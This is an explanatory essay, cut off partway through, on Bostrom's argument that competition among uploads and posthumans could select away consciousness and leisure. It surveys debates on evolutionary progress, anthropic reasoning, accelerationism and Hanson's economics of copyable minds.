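# The argument that competition among posthumans could select away consciousness and leisure

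## The argument in outline and where it came from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that competition among the descendants of present-day humans could destroy what makes life worth living without making civilisation any poorer or less clever. He asked readers to imagine an "uninhabited society" with great wealth and very advanced technology. It contains many kinds of complex structure, some smarter and more intricate than anything that exists now. None of them is conscious, so nobody benefits from the wealth.

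He also considered a less extreme future, in which the inhabitants are conscious but spend all their time on dull work, because those who stop to do anything else fall behind. Either future could come about without a war, an accident or a malicious designer, because some kinds of mind copy themselves or acquire resources faster than others and over time come to make up most of the population. If the fastest kinds happen to have no experiences, or no leisure, the same will be true of most of the population.

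Bostrom held that nobody has good grounds for ruling out this outcome, though he did not predict it. He also held that if the world is heading toward it, only one sort of political arrangement could prevent it.

### Selection, uploads, consciousness and value

Selection happens in any population whose members differ from one another and pass on their differences, if some of those differences affect how far each type spreads. When bacteria meet an antibiotic, the few that resist it survive and divide, and before long most of the colony is resistant. This requires neither intent nor genes. Firms that reproduce their methods in new branches meet the conditions for selection, and so would computer programs that copy themselves.

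Fitness here means how well a type spreads compared with its rivals, not how much merit it has. Bostrom gives the example of a plague that kills every mammal on Earth. The pathogens would have proved fitter than the mammals, but nobody would conclude that the outcome was good.

Bostrom has in mind a population made up largely of uploads. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) defines an upload as a mind transferred from a brain to a computer, which then emulates the computations of the brain's neural network. If the transfer succeeds, the person's memories, skills, values and consciousness survive. Nobody has yet uploaded a human being. The same paper uses "posthuman" for a society of beings with far longer lives and far greater mental and physical powers than ours, which humans might one day be able to become. Uploads matter to the argument because a mind stored as data is easy to copy and alter,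 and the same would be true of artificial minds.

Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience. There is something it is like to taste coffee or have a toothache, and presumably nothing it is like to be a pocket calculator. Consciousness is distinct from intelligence, because a system could plan, speak and prove theorems better than any person, and one could still ask whether it experiences anything. Bostrom assumes that a computer can be conscious if it runs the right processes, so uploads would start out with experiences they could later lose. A reader who thinks no computer could ever be conscious should expect a society without consciousness sooner, when a machine replaces the last biological brain, because uploads would have no consciousness for selection to remove.

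The last distinction is between instrumental and intrinsic value. Money has instrumental value because it is good for what it brings about. Most people would say that an evening with friends also has intrinsic value, since it is worth having even if nothing comes of it. Bostrom observes that people already grant only instrumental value to some very complex things. A multinational corporation is highly organised, but few people suppose that it feels anything beyond what its staff feel, and people close it down without remorse when it no longer serves anyone.

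Selection acts only on a trait's effects. A trait that is valuable for its own sake therefore lasts only as long as it also helps its bearers survive and reproduce, or at least hinders them too little to matter. Humans enjoy play and conversation partly because a liking for them helped their ancestors do both, and Bostrom asks what reason there is to think that it will keep helping. He uses the term "eudaemonic agents" for those that keep both consciousness and activities they value for their own sake.

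### The argument step by step

Bostrom does not number his premises. One can set out his reasoning like this:

1. Evolution has produced complex, conscious and intelligent creatures in the past, but this record is not a good reason to expect that it will go on producing what we value. (Bostrom's name for the opposite belief is the Panglossian view.)
2. Uploads and artificial minds could copy themselves almost instantly and could change their own make-up. Selection among them would work much faster than it does among biological humans.
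3. Under those conditions the fittest agents might be ones that have handed over so many of their mental functions that no conscious being remains, or ones that are conscious but do nothing for its own sake.
4. If agents like these are the fittest, then eudaemonic agents will, unless somebody intervenes, either die out or shrink to an ever smaller share of the world's population and wealth. Both outcomes would be disasters.
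5. A country or group that protected its eudaemonic members at some cost to its productivity would lose ground to rivals that did not. Only a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, has no outside rivals and could keep the protection going.

The conclusion is that, if premises 3 and 4 describe what happens when nobody intervenes, only a singleton that takes control of evolution can avert a permanent disaster.

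Bostrom explicitly makes his conclusion conditional. He writes that there is "no strong reason either for or against" the assumption that the dystopian course is the default. He supports premise 3 mostly with possibilities that nobody has ruled out. Minds of the human type, he says, may be the best design only under the constraints of human neurology, and some other design may do better once engineers can copy and recombine parts of minds at will. These possibilities make confidence unreasonable, but they fall far short of supporting a forecast.

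As I reconstruct it, the argument has two conclusions, which are open to different objections. The first is that we should be agnostic about where unguided evolution leads. Someone could overturn it by showing that consciousness and play will remain competitive advantages, for example because no unconscious system can do the same work with as few resources. The second is the conditional about the remedy. That objection would not refute it, but would remove any reason to act on it. To refute the conditional, a critic has to find a way of protecting eudaemonic agents that works in a world with many competing powers.

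Bostrom also states the danger much more cautiously than the cure. He uses "might" in premise 3, but in premise 5 he says flatly that only a singleton could rein in evolution. A reader can fully share his agnosticism about the future and still think premise 5 is too strong. The conditional is also not a recommendation. Bostrom treats the choice of policies for now as a separate question, and he warns that a singleton could bring its own risks, including a permanent, global oppressive regime.

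Bostrom also narrows the argument by setting aside all sudden catastrophes, including nuclear war, engineered disease and an artificial intelligence with badly chosen goals, as well as futures in which life becomes simpler. He supposes that complexity and intelligence keep increasing, as an optimist about evolution would hope, and asks whether things could still go wrong.

### Machine successors and the history of the essay

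In the late 1980s and the 1990s, some futurists looked forward to machines taking over from human beings. Among the best known was Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. organism.earth's *All quotes from Hans Moravec's Mind Children* includes his prediction of a world where the human race "has been swept away by the tide of cultural change" and replaced by its own artificial offspring. He insisted that this was "not oblivion". In Charles Platt's Wired profile *Superhumanism* (1995), extracted on Elon University's page of the same name, Moravec describes the robots as a continuation of us. He said they would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of the adults before them. He added that in the long run robots were much more likely to resurrect us than our biological children were.

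Bostrom agrees with much of this. He thinks it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon, and he says outright that replacing biological humans with machines is not what would make the uninhabited society worthless. He objects that such a society would lack even "the right kind of machines", meaning conscious ones whose welfare matters. The comparison with children shows where he and Moravec disagree. Parents can be at ease about their children taking over because children reliably have experiences and a capacity for enjoyment, as their parents did. If competition determines what the machines are like, we need some reason, beyond calling them our children, to believe they will resemble us in these respects too.

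Bostrom had the core of the idea by the end of 1999. After the science-fiction writer Bruce Sterling published a piece about posthumans in *Nature*, Bostrom sent the editor a letter in reply and shared it with a mailing list as *RE: Posthumans in Nature* (Bostrom, 1999). He thought Sterling's posthumans were far too human. He pointed out that software can copy itself in a fraction of a second, so computing resources would soon run short, and that evolutionary theory "predicts" that the winners would be forms of life that had "cast away all human rudiments" not contributing to their reproductive success. The letter describes the same mechanism as his later essay, but states the outcome unconditionally. Bostrom objected that Sterling had failed to imagine how different the future would be, but he did not lament that future or ask whether it would be worth having.

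A draft of the essay circulated in May 2001, and a summary of it reached print before the essay did. The summary is an appendix to *Existential Risks*, the article that, as Bostrom (2009) later put it, introduced the concept of existential risk. An existential risk is one that threatens either to annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or to curtail its potential permanently and drastically. Bostrom sorted such risks into four classes, with a nod to T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper":

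- In a bang, a sudden disaster wipes out intelligent life.
- In a crunch, humanity survives but never reaches a posthuman stage.
- In a shriek, it reaches that stage, but realises only a very narrow band of what was possible and desirable.
- In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation arises and then evolves, "gradually but irrevocably", towards the loss of what we value.

The definition of a whimper covers both the complete disappearance of the things we value and their survival "to only a minuscule degree of what could have been achieved". A galaxy full of mindless industry would therefore still count even if it contained a small colony of happy, conscious beings.

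Bostrom listed two whimpers, apart from a catch-all for the unforeseen. The first is that evolutionary development erodes "our potential or even our core values", and the second is that a hostile alien civilisation slowly conquers ours. He said that both appeared to have significant probability, and since he tried to order each list by likelihood, he evidently thought the evolutionary one more probable. He gave no figure for it, and his only overall estimate was that it would be misguided to put the total chance of existential disaster below 25 per cent. Calling the probability significant sounds bolder than the agnosticism of the finished essay, but the two are compatible, because someone with no strong reason for or against a hypothesis should not give it a probability close to zero. He also thought the matter more urgent than its slow pace suggests, because near-term choices might commit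 the world to an irreversible course.

The appendix gives the argument in eleven steps, which Bostrom describes as a suggestive narrative and not a rigorous proof. Its losers are "hobbyists", agents who spend some of their resources on unproductive pursuits, and the possibility that the winners might not be conscious appears only in a parenthesis. In the later essay, that possibility is the first of two full scenarios. In 2002 Bostrom wrote that an outcome in which the hobbyists keep everything they own while other agents claim nearly all the rest of the universe "may or may not qualify as a whimper", depending on the details. In the essay he calls the same outcome a disaster because of the opportunities lost.

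Bostrom finished the essay in the autumn of 2004 and announced it on SL4, a mailing list for people interested in superhuman artificial intelligence. Michael Wilson's reply of 1 October, *Re: The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), quotes the announcement, in which Bostrom says the piece had been "half-written" since 2001. The essay appeared in 2004 in the second volume of *Death and Anti-Death*, a series edited by Charles Tandy. The version now on Bostrom's website cites works from 2008 and 2009, so he kept revising it after publication, and passages quoted with the date 2004 may have been written a few years later.

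When Bostrom's essay reached SL4, members were already arguing about whether a mind would work better without subjective experience. Wilson was sure that a mind built to reason correctly would always be more efficient than one built around human-style experience, though he did not want humanity to give up that experience for efficiency. Jeff Medina saw nothing to gain from losing it, and remarked that the blind are not fitter than the sighted. Neither had evidence beyond general views about how minds work. Bostrom also assumes in the essay that at least some people alive today would give up leisure if doing so made them fitter. Another member, Sebastian Hagen, gave this assumption some support when he told the list that turning himself into an "All-Work-And-No-Fun" mind might well be among the first things he did after uploading.

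## Whether evolution tends toward what we value

Bostrom's first premise rejects the Panglossian view, which he named after Dr Pangloss, the tutor in Voltaire's *Candide* who insists that this is the best of all possible worlds. Biologists use the name differently, for the habit of explaining every feature of an organism as an adaptation, which Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin attacked as the "Panglossian paradigm" in 1979. A Panglossian in Bostrom's sense can admit that nature is full of waste and cruelty and still believe that evolution, which started with bacteria and produced creatures capable of love, music and mathematics, will probably go on to produce things at least as good.

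### The case for a direction

The journalist Robert Wright defended a belief of this sort in *Nonzero* (2000), without appealing to a mysterious vital force. In Metanexus' *Nonzero*, his summary of the book, he argues that natural selection was almost certain, given enough time, to produce a species about as intelligent as ours and capable of culture. Once cultural change sped up in the late Stone Age, societies were almost certain to grow until they spanned the planet. Wright also suggests that a process with so clear a direction may serve a higher purpose, but the rest of his argument doesn't depend on this.

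Wright's title comes from game theory. In a zero-sum game, such as tennis, one player's gain is the other's loss, while in a non-zero-sum game both can gain or both can lose. The relationship between genes in one body is non-zero-sum because they mostly survive or perish together, so selection favours genes that cooperate. Trade is also non-zero-sum, and better transport and communication let people trade over longer distances and with more strangers. Wright thinks that in the long run non-zero-sum games yield more mutual benefit than exploitation, and that both organisms and societies have grown more complex as a result.

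Competition has the same effect. In a *New Yorker* essay adapted from the book, Wright (1999) describes the bombardier beetle, which stores a harmless chemical mixture in one compartment and a catalyst in another, and combines them into a scalding spray when attacked. Skunks and one species of mouse have evolved ways of making the beetle discharge its spray harmlessly before they eat it. Biologists call this an arms race, and it can increase intelligence as well as improve weapons. Harry Jerison studied mammalian remains spanning tens of millions of years and found that brains grew relative to bodies in both North American carnivores and the herbivores they hunted. Comparable herbivores in South America, which Wright says had no predators, showed almost no such growth.

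Simon Conway Morris, a palaeontologist at Cambridge, relies instead on convergence, the tendency of separate lineages to arrive at the same solution independently. His lecture *Life's Solution* gives the example of carbonic anhydrase, an enzyme that hydrates carbon dioxide and has evolved at least five times. He expects to find it wherever there is carbon-based life. Sperm whales and elephants have also arrived at strikingly similar societies. Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution*, calls the whole process "remarkably predictable". He had already written in his book *Life's Solution* that if humans had not evolved, "something more-or-less identical would have emerged sooner or later". By his later book *The Runes of Evolution*, he held that eyes, limbs, intelligence and tool-making are all inevitable once life emerges, according to the University of Cambridge's *Map of life predicts ET. So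 where is he*.

Together, these arguments make the Panglossian view respectable. Arms races drive evolutionary change, and convergence suggests that this change has a limited number of possible outcomes, including some we value. Altruism between relatives and altruism between unrelated animals that trade favours have each evolved many times. Vampire bats, for example, give blood to a hungry companion that will return the favour later. In humans, both kinds of altruism involve affection and sympathy, and Wright thinks something similar would probably have evolved anyway.

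### Gould's drunkard

Gould, a palaeontologist at Harvard, became the best-known opponent of the idea that evolution brings progress, although he had first believed that most animal groups improve over time. *Punctuated equilibria in the 1970s* (Dresow, 2025) describes how he had to renounce that belief.

Gould's *Wonderful Life* (1989) describes the Burgess Shale, a Cambrian fossil bed in Canada with many body plans that have no living counterpart. Gould saw no sign that the few survivors were superior to the many that died out. He concluded that if one could replay the tape of life, evolution would follow a path "radically different from the road actually taken" (quoted in *Alternative Pathways in Astrobiology*). His *The Evolution of Life on the Earth* (1994) lists four events on which our existence depended. The lineage of *Pikaia*, a small and very rare swimmer in the shale, had to survive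 when most others did not. An unpromising group of fishes had to evolve fin bones strong enough to bear weight on land. A large object had to hit the Earth and wipe out the dinosaurs, after 100 million years in which mammals had been insignificant. Finally, a few African primates had to stand upright.

In *Full House* (1996), Gould sets out to explain why the most complex creatures alive today are more complex than anything that lived three billion years ago. He argues that life began about as simple as it could be, against what he calls a "left wall", and had room to spread only toward greater complexity. He compares this to a drunk staggering along a pavement between a wall and the street. The drunk is as likely to lurch one way as the other, but the wall stops him and the kerb does not, so he eventually ends up in the road.

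Suppose a thousand drunks start at the wall and each takes 10,000 sideways steps, with equal chances of moving towards the wall or away from it. The most common final position is still close to the wall, but the average distance from it is about 80 steps, and the farthest drunk will probably be more than 300 steps away. If they carry on, both distances grow roughly with the square root of the number of steps, even though nothing draws anybody towards the street. Bacteria are like the drunks who are still beside the wall. Gould (1995), in *The Pattern of Life's History*, holds that the most common level of complexity among living things has never changed and never will. He adds that if there were a drive towards complexity, it was slow to act, since for five-sixths of life's history there were only single cells.

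If selection generally favours complexity, then among lineages that start well above the minimum and can move in either direction, more should gain complexity than lose it. A random walk predicts no such bias. Daniel McShea looked for one in the vertebrae of mammals and George Boyajian in the suture lines of ammonite shells, and neither found it. Gould admitted that two studies were too few to generalise from. He thought a general drive toward complexity unlikely anyway, because a parasite that has lost most of its anatomy inside a host can do as well as its more complex relatives.

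Broderick (1997), in *Stephen Jay Gould and Progress*, soon brought the argument to the Extropians, a mailing list of enthusiasts for technology and self-transformation, among whom Bostrom's essay took shape. A decade later the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Beware of Stephen J. Gould*, accused Gould of deliberately misrepresenting other biologists as naive believers in progress. This complaint concerns Gould's honesty towards his colleagues and does not refute the argument about the wall.

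Wright's reply is a stronger objection. Gould reasoned that species adapt to local environments, and that because climates and sea levels change at random, adaptation should wander at random too. Wright points out that an animal's environment consists largely of other living things. If their average complexity rises at all, even by chance, each species adapts to more complex neighbours, and its own adaptations make their environment more complex still. He complains that Gould's two books on the subject never mention arms races, but Gould does discuss one in the 1994 article. He accepts there that crabs' claws and the shells of their prey have grown stronger together, but regards this as a local trend that cannot explain why crabs exist at all. Jerison's findings support Wright, since mammals are far enough from the wall of minimal complexity for their brains to have shrunk if smaller brains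 had been an advantage, but they concern only a few lineages in one class of animals.

Complexity might also increase even if it has no lower limit and gives organisms no advantage. In *The Missing Two-Thirds of Evolutionary Theory*, Brandon and McShea object to assuming by default that natural selection alone governs evolution. They argue that parts that start out alike tend to become different as random changes accumulate, so complexity, meaning the number of different kinds of part, will increase unless selection prevents it. If they are right, an increase in complexity is not evidence that complexity is useful, let alone good.

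Both sides of the older dispute had evidence. *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression of extremophile fishes* accepts in its introduction that chance events happen and that evolution can repeat itself, and asks whether biologists can predict the circumstances in which evolution will do so. The answer may also depend on the period they choose. *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* warns that populations that converge on a nearby fitness peak in the short run need not reach the highest peak in the long run.

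Wright also makes an argument that answers much of *Wonderful Life*. He agrees that humans are here by luck, but compares evolution to a lottery, which will have a winner even though each player is very unlikely to win. Without *Pikaia*, the descendants of some other animal might have become clever. The analogy doesn't show whether they would also have been conscious or capable of friendship.

### What our own existence can tell us

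Bostrom's first objection to the Panglossian view is that it overlooks an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because nobody can gather evidence where there are no observers. Intelligent life did arise, but it could still have been very unlikely. Past progress may have been a run of luck, and we would find a history of progress behind us even if it was.

Suppose intelligent life arises on planets like the early Earth with probability 0.9 under one hypothesis and 0.001 under another. Somebody who thought the two equally likely, and who watched a single such planet from outside, would learn a great deal by seeing intelligence arise on it. That event is 900 times more probable under the first hypothesis, so by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the starting odds by this ratio, the odds in its favor would move from 1:1 to 900:1.

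We are not in that position, because we could never have found that our own planet had no intelligent life. Out of a million such planets, about 900,000 produce an intelligent species on the optimistic hypothesis, and about 1,000 do on the pessimistic one. In both cases, every one of those species can trace an unbroken line of ancestors to itself and may well conclude that evolution was bound to produce something like it. Once we condition on there being observers, the probability that they find intelligence on their own planet is 1 under either hypothesis, so the odds stay at 1 to 1.

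Philosophers disagree about whether to reason like this. According to the self-indication assumption, your own existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist, in proportion to how many more there are. If each intelligent species has about the same number of members, the optimistic hypothesis implies 900 times as many observers, which restores the odds of 900 to 1. Bostrom rejects the assumption. In *Anthropic Bias* (2002) he imagines physicists about to run an experiment to decide between two theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. A philosopher tells them not to bother, since the theory with more observers is already almost certain to be true. Bostrom finds this absurd, while defenders of the assumption reply that rival assumptions have consequences at least as strange. Anyone who accepts the assumption can treat our existence as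 strong evidence that intelligence was likely to arise, but this gives them no evidence about what will happen to intelligence next.

Some evidence avoids the problem. Humans could have evolved even if whales and elephants had not developed complicated societies, so we might have looked for such societies and found none. Carl Shulman and Bostrom used this kind of evidence in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Conway Morris's examples therefore carry more weight than our own case, but only for the later stages of evolution. Whales, elephants and people all inherited complex cells, nerves and backbones from common ancestors, so convergence among them cannot show whether one of those earlier steps was a fluke.

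### Complexity, intelligence and value

Bostrom's second objection holds even if past progress was no accident, because a trend lasts only as long as its causes do. Wright estimates that human ancestors' brains grew for about three million years. During that time, a larger brain helped its owner make tools, keep allies and raise children. A world of uploads would change both the conditions and the creatures, so we cannot infer from the old trend which traits selection would favor there.

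People who talk about evolutionary progress tend to conflate three claims: that complexity rises, that intelligence rises and that value rises. Complexity can rise without much intelligence, as it did in the beetle's spray. Intelligence can also rise without value rising. Wright thinks male chimpanzees have become cleverer by scheming against one another for rank and mates, but their skill at plotting has not obviously made the world better. Bostrom grants for the sake of argument that complexity and intelligence will keep rising, but he denies that value must rise with them, as his uninhabited society illustrates.

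Wright imagines nearly the same world. On his "planet X", brainy two-legged organisms talk with subtlety, create art and watch television, but feel nothing. He says that words such as "right" and "wrong" would make no sense there. Unlike Bostrom, he does not fear that we might be heading there, because he finds it most plausible that sentience naturally accompanies complex information processing. On this view, evolution produces more sentience as it makes information processing more complex, so he can call evolution "a veritable machine for making meaning".

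This argument depends on the link between processing and sentience, which the history of life does not establish. Wright himself says that on the mainstream scientific view, consciousness has no effect on behaviour. If that view is right, selection never favoured consciousness, and animals are conscious only because the link happens to hold for brains like theirs. Wright also mentions that the link might hold only for organic processing. In that case a civilisation of machines would lack consciousness, like planet X, however sophisticated it became.

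Wright also does not think that consciousness guarantees goodness, since a creature that can feel joy can also suffer. He says that love is partial, and gives the example of a Texas mother who plotted a murder to help her daughter become a cheerleader. He attributes the moral progress he does find to interdependence. The Greek city-states began to treat one another's citizens better when they needed one another against the Persians, and people today don't have to love the workers who build Toyotas to see that bombing them would be unwise. This ought to worry a Panglossian, because if people respect others because they need them, they have less reason to respect those they no longer need. Bostrom's eudaemonic agents could easily end up in that group.

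Gould offers a further reason to doubt that selection will keep favouring what we value. He thinks that much of what the human brain does is a by-product. The brain grew large for a few reasons that mattered on the African savannah, and a large brain could also read, write and do thousands of other things. He calls such by-products "spandrels", after the triangular spaces left over where a dome rests on arches. If much of what we value arose this way, it has lasted because it came with something useful. An engineer who could take minds apart might keep the useful part and leave out the rest, and even simple replicators in the laboratory have lost functions that no longer gave them a net advantage.

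A person can accept all this and still want to change human nature. Verdoux (2009), in *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future*, argues that historical progress is an illusion and is pessimistic about posthumanity, yet thinks we have a moral duty to pursue enhancement.

### From fitter to better

One can avoid these difficulties by holding that whatever wins is better because it won. Wright reconstructs how some social Darwinists of the early twentieth century reached this view. They thought natural selection must be God's work because it leads to creatures as majestic as ourselves, and so the survival of the fittest must have His blessing even when the strong crush the weak.

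T. H. Huxley, Darwin's most famous defender, had attacked this kind of reasoning in his Oxford lecture *Evolution and Ethics* (1893). He blamed the word "fittest", which suggests "best" and so seems to imply moral approval. What is fittest depends on the conditions. If the northern hemisphere cooled again, Huxley said, the fittest plants might be lichens, diatoms and the microscopic organisms that turn snow red. He also rejected the appeal to the evolution of our moral feelings, because our immoral feelings have evolved too, and a thief follows nature as much as a philanthropist does. He concluded that a society makes ethical progress by combating the "cosmic process", not by imitating it or running away from it.

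Bostrom makes Huxley's point about lichens with a more brutal example, a plague whose germs prove fitter than all the mammals they kill. He also proposes taking control of evolution, which is close to Huxley's conclusion. Both assume we can judge the results of selection by a standard that doesn't come from selection.

Nick Land, a British philosopher who taught at Warwick in the 1990s, refuses to judge the process by human standards. In his essay *Meltdown* (1994), he treats capitalism and technology as a single runaway process and writes, not as a warning, that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future". In the 2013 blog post *Against Orthogonality*, he argued that a mind devoted to improving its own intelligence will beat any mind that uses its intelligence for something else, and he asked readers whether they really wanted to fight this. In *Hell-Baked* (2015), he embraced the label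 of social Darwinism and concluded that "everything of value has been built in Hell", meaning that nature has only ever made worthwhile things by mercilessly eliminating failures.

Bostrom could accept most of Land's prediction, since the hobbyists in his own scenario lose to agents without hobbies for much the same reason. Bostrom and Land disagree about whether to welcome this outcome, and Land's argument for welcoming it has a gap. If everything valuable did come out of ruthless selection, it would follow that selection can produce value, which Bostrom does not deny, but not that whatever it produces next will be valuable. To reach that conclusion, Land has to count intelligence as good in itself, whatever it is used for and whether or not anybody experiences anything. This is a judgement about value, which nobody can support by showing that the more intelligent agents win.

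The effective accelerationists, who came together on Twitter in 2022, hold a more optimistic version of the same idea. Two of them, writing as Beff Jezos and Bayeslord, set it out that year in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. (*Forbes* later identified Jezos as the physicist Guillaume Verdon.) They believe thermodynamics favours forms of matter good at capturing and using free energy, and they see the growth of civilisation as part of the same tendency. They want to follow the "will of the universe" and profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" of life and intelligence.

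Bostrom has no such allegiance either, and would ask whether the machines that replace us will be conscious. The *Notes* speak of carrying the light of "consciousness/intelligence" to the stars, as if intelligence required consciousness. The appeal to physics does not help, because a plague captures free energy too, and a tendency in nature can be real without being a reason to assist it.

The investor Marc Andreessen took up the cause in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He borrows Land's phrase "techno-capital machine" but says that the machine works for us and "may be the most pro-human thing there is", with which Land would hardly agree. Andreessen predicts that what wins will be good for human beings, much as the Extropians expected of free markets, rather than deferring to whatever wins. This is the Panglossian view again, and it needs the same evidence about conditions that have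 not yet arisen.

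## How cheap copying pushes incomes down to subsistence

The traits that selection would favour among uploads depend on how they would earn a living. Bostrom took his account of this from Robin Hanson, whose *If Uploads Come First* appeared in the magazine *Extropy* in 1994, ten years before Bostrom's essay. Hanson, now an economist at George Mason University, had by then spent nine years in artificial intelligence research.

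Hanson supposes that people learn to copy a brain into software before they learn to write equally intelligent software from scratch. Programmers can move a program to a new kind of machine without understanding how the program works, and he thinks engineers could do the same with a brain once they have a good enough model of its smallest parts. These copies, called uploads, would then appear while most work still required human minds.

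### The contract lawyer

A human worker takes about two decades to raise and train, but a copy of an upload has all the original's skills as soon as it starts running. The number of workers could therefore grow as fast as factories could build computers and bodies for them, as long as someone paid for it and nobody stopped it.

Hanson imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer. She has no particular wish for more people like herself, but somebody offers to pay for a copy. She will keep her job, spouse and possessions, so the copy will start with nothing. Hanson thinks she might well agree if she expects the copy to have a life worth living, and that this depends on whether the copy's wages will cover some minimum standard of living. If wages are well above the minimum, a lender can pay for the new computer, and the copy can repay the loan out of her earnings and still be glad to exist.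 The lawyer may also enjoy the company of her copies or resent the competition, which will change the income she insists on, but she will agree at some expected income.

Suppose clients spend 100 million dollars a year on contracts whatever the price, and a thousand lawyers share the work and earn 100,000 dollars each. One of them is an upload who will accept 20,000. She keeps copying herself as long as the market wage is higher than that, and each new copy pushes the wage down, until there are 5,000 lawyers earning 20,000 each. By then the other 999 original lawyers, who all wanted more than 20,000, have lost their jobs, and she and her copies do all the work.

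Hanson argues that wages would fall to subsistence even if most uploads refused to copy themselves. Only a few need to be willing, as long as there are too many of them to conspire to keep wages high. Wages would fall more slowly in trades where no upload has experience, but they would still fall, because lenders would finance a copy to learn any trade that paid enough. He allows that a large family of copies might lack the variety of thought that creative work needs, and that early uploads without good bodies would threaten programmers' wages sooner than janitors'.

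### How the lowest bidder's values spread

At this stage wages have fallen to the least that some capable person will accept, which may still be enough to live comfortably. Hanson distinguishes this limit, which depends on people's values, from the subsistence limit. If a worker at the subsistence limit lived on any less, her productivity would drop so much that she could not earn enough to support even that lower standard of living. Few productive people today would work for bare subsistence, so if values stayed the same, wages would stop falling well before that point.

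Hanson expects copying to change which values are common. A copy inherits the original's values along with her skills, far more reliably than a child inherits a parent's. The people willing to work for the least make the most copies, so most uploads soon share the values of a few unusual volunteers.

Lenders speed this up because they want their money back and so look for capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values". Hanson also says someone might try to alter an upload's values with the equivalent of drugs, or even torture, restarting from the same saved state after each failure. He does not advocate this, and he suspects that human values vary enough to make it unnecessary.

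Attitudes to death would change too. A copy made for a risky venture may run out of money and lose the computer it runs on. Somebody who considers this no worse than forgetting a drunken party can take risks that others would refuse. Raising children would be a poor investment when a trained adult is so easy to copy, although Hanson thinks the desire to have them may be the hardest to select away.

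Hanson based the general claim that selection shapes values in this way on *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, in which Hansson and Stuart (1990) modelled an economy where population size depends on people's choices and natural selection acts on their preferences. In equilibrium, everyone has the preferences that maximise fitness with the resources available, and the population is the largest the environment can sustain. People behave as if they cared about every later generation as much as their own. Collins (2013) explains in *Natural selection and saving* that they follow the "golden rule" of saving, which gives the highest steady level of consumption across generations, and that people in rich Western countries save much less than this.

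The model describes where selection leads after enough generations, not how quickly, so its mismatch with real savers does not refute it. Hanson makes a similar point about family size. He regards Europe's shrinking populations as a temporary result of rapid change, and notes that the few centuries of rising wealth cover only about a dozen generations. Uploads could go through a dozen rounds of copying in far less time.

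Hanson expects saving to matter among uploads too. He predicts that those who copy themselves merely because they like having copies will become numerous at first, then lose ground to those who invest. In *Evolved Preferences*, Hanson (1997) drew a similar conclusion from work by Lawrence Blume and David Easley, who found that asexual reproduction selects for investors with the greatest patience and the most accurate beliefs. He foresaw a future of "very patient risk-averse asexual Bayesians", whom he contrasted with the impatient young men of science fiction.

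### A growth model with machine workers

People have feared for two centuries that machines would ruin workers, but wages have risen for most of that time. In a 1998 paper, Hanson used a standard growth model to try to show how the same economy could produce both the past rise in wages and a future fall. A later version of the paper is titled *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*.

A machine complements human labour if it does one job and so makes people in other jobs more productive, as accounting software does for a shopkeeper. It substitutes for labour if it takes over the shopkeeper's own job. In the simplest version of the model, output Y is

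Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

Here A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital, from factories to education. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. Ordinary computers complement labour, so they have their own term. Machines intelligent enough to replace a person count as labour, so L = H + U, where H is human workers and U is machine workers.

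While computers are expensive, nobody builds machine workers, and human wages rise with output per person. Once computers are cheap enough, investors buy machine workers until those workers earn the same return as other computers. From then on, employers don't have to pay a human more than the cost of renting a machine to do the same work, and wages fall as fast as the price of computers.

The model also gives a rate of growth. Let a be the rate at which technology improves, h the growth rate of the human population and p the rate at which computer prices fall. Without machine workers, output grows steadily at

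(a + αh + γp) / (1 − β − γ)

With them, it grows at

(a + (α + γ)p) / (1 − β − γ − α)

Labour's exponent α used to multiply the slow growth of the human population, but now it multiplies the rapid fall in computer prices. The exponent now also makes the denominator smaller, because the economy can spend part of its output on making more workers, who produce more output.

Hanson calls his numbers conservative. He sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02, and assumes that technology improves by 1 per cent a year, the human population grows by 1.5 per cent a year, and computer prices halve every two years, so that p is about 0.35. The first formula then gives growth of 4.3 per cent a year, which doubles output every 16 years, and the second gives 45 per cent, which doubles it every 18 months. The population of machine workers doubles about every ten months, so output per worker halves every two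 years.

Humans could still grow richer if they keep a constant share of the capital, because their income would then rise with total output even as their wages collapse. Their wages might recover too, if people will always pay to have a human perform certain services. To model this, Hanson lets labour's exponent fall to 0.05 instead of zero. Output then doubles every 27 months, and human wages rise with it. In a further version, machines take over jobs one by one, starting where the human advantage is smallest, and his main results still hold.

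The model supports the 1994 essay less than it seems to. It assumes what the story of the contract lawyer was meant to show, that machine workers multiply as fast as the demand for labour requires, and it does not address whether they want to be copied. It also shows that falling wages need not mean growing hardship for machines. They live at subsistence from the start because their pay always just covers the rent of their hardware, and their pay falls because the hardware is getting cheaper.

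### Bostrom's evolutionary disequilibrium

Thomas Malthus argued around 1800 that higher wages would lead workers to raise more children, whose competition would push wages down again. Bostrom thinks the last two centuries, which seem to have proved Malthus wrong, have only postponed this result. Average income can rise only while the economy grows faster than the population. Bostrom says it has done so because people do not much want to maximise their number of descendants and because humans reproduce slowly.

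Hardly anyone tries to have as many offspring as possible. If people did, men would donate sperm at every opportunity and women would donate eggs. People have inherited desires for sex and for raising children, which used to be enough to produce large families, but birth control has changed that. Bostrom calls this mismatch an evolutionary disequilibrium. If technology and society stayed as they are, he would expect our descendants to evolve a direct desire for offspring or an aversion to contraception.

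Culture might raise birth rates sooner than genetic evolution does. The Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that opposes birth control, average nine children per woman. Bostrom also cites findings that Roman Catholic women have about 20 per cent higher reproductive fitness than women of other religions, and that women with a university education have 35 per cent lower fitness than women with less than seven years of schooling. Such differences take generations to matter much among humans, but Bostrom thinks a population of uploads might double in days or less.

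If a single upload and all its copies each copied themselves once a day, there would be 1,024 of them after ten days and more than a billion after thirty. On day 266 their number would pass 10^80, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe.

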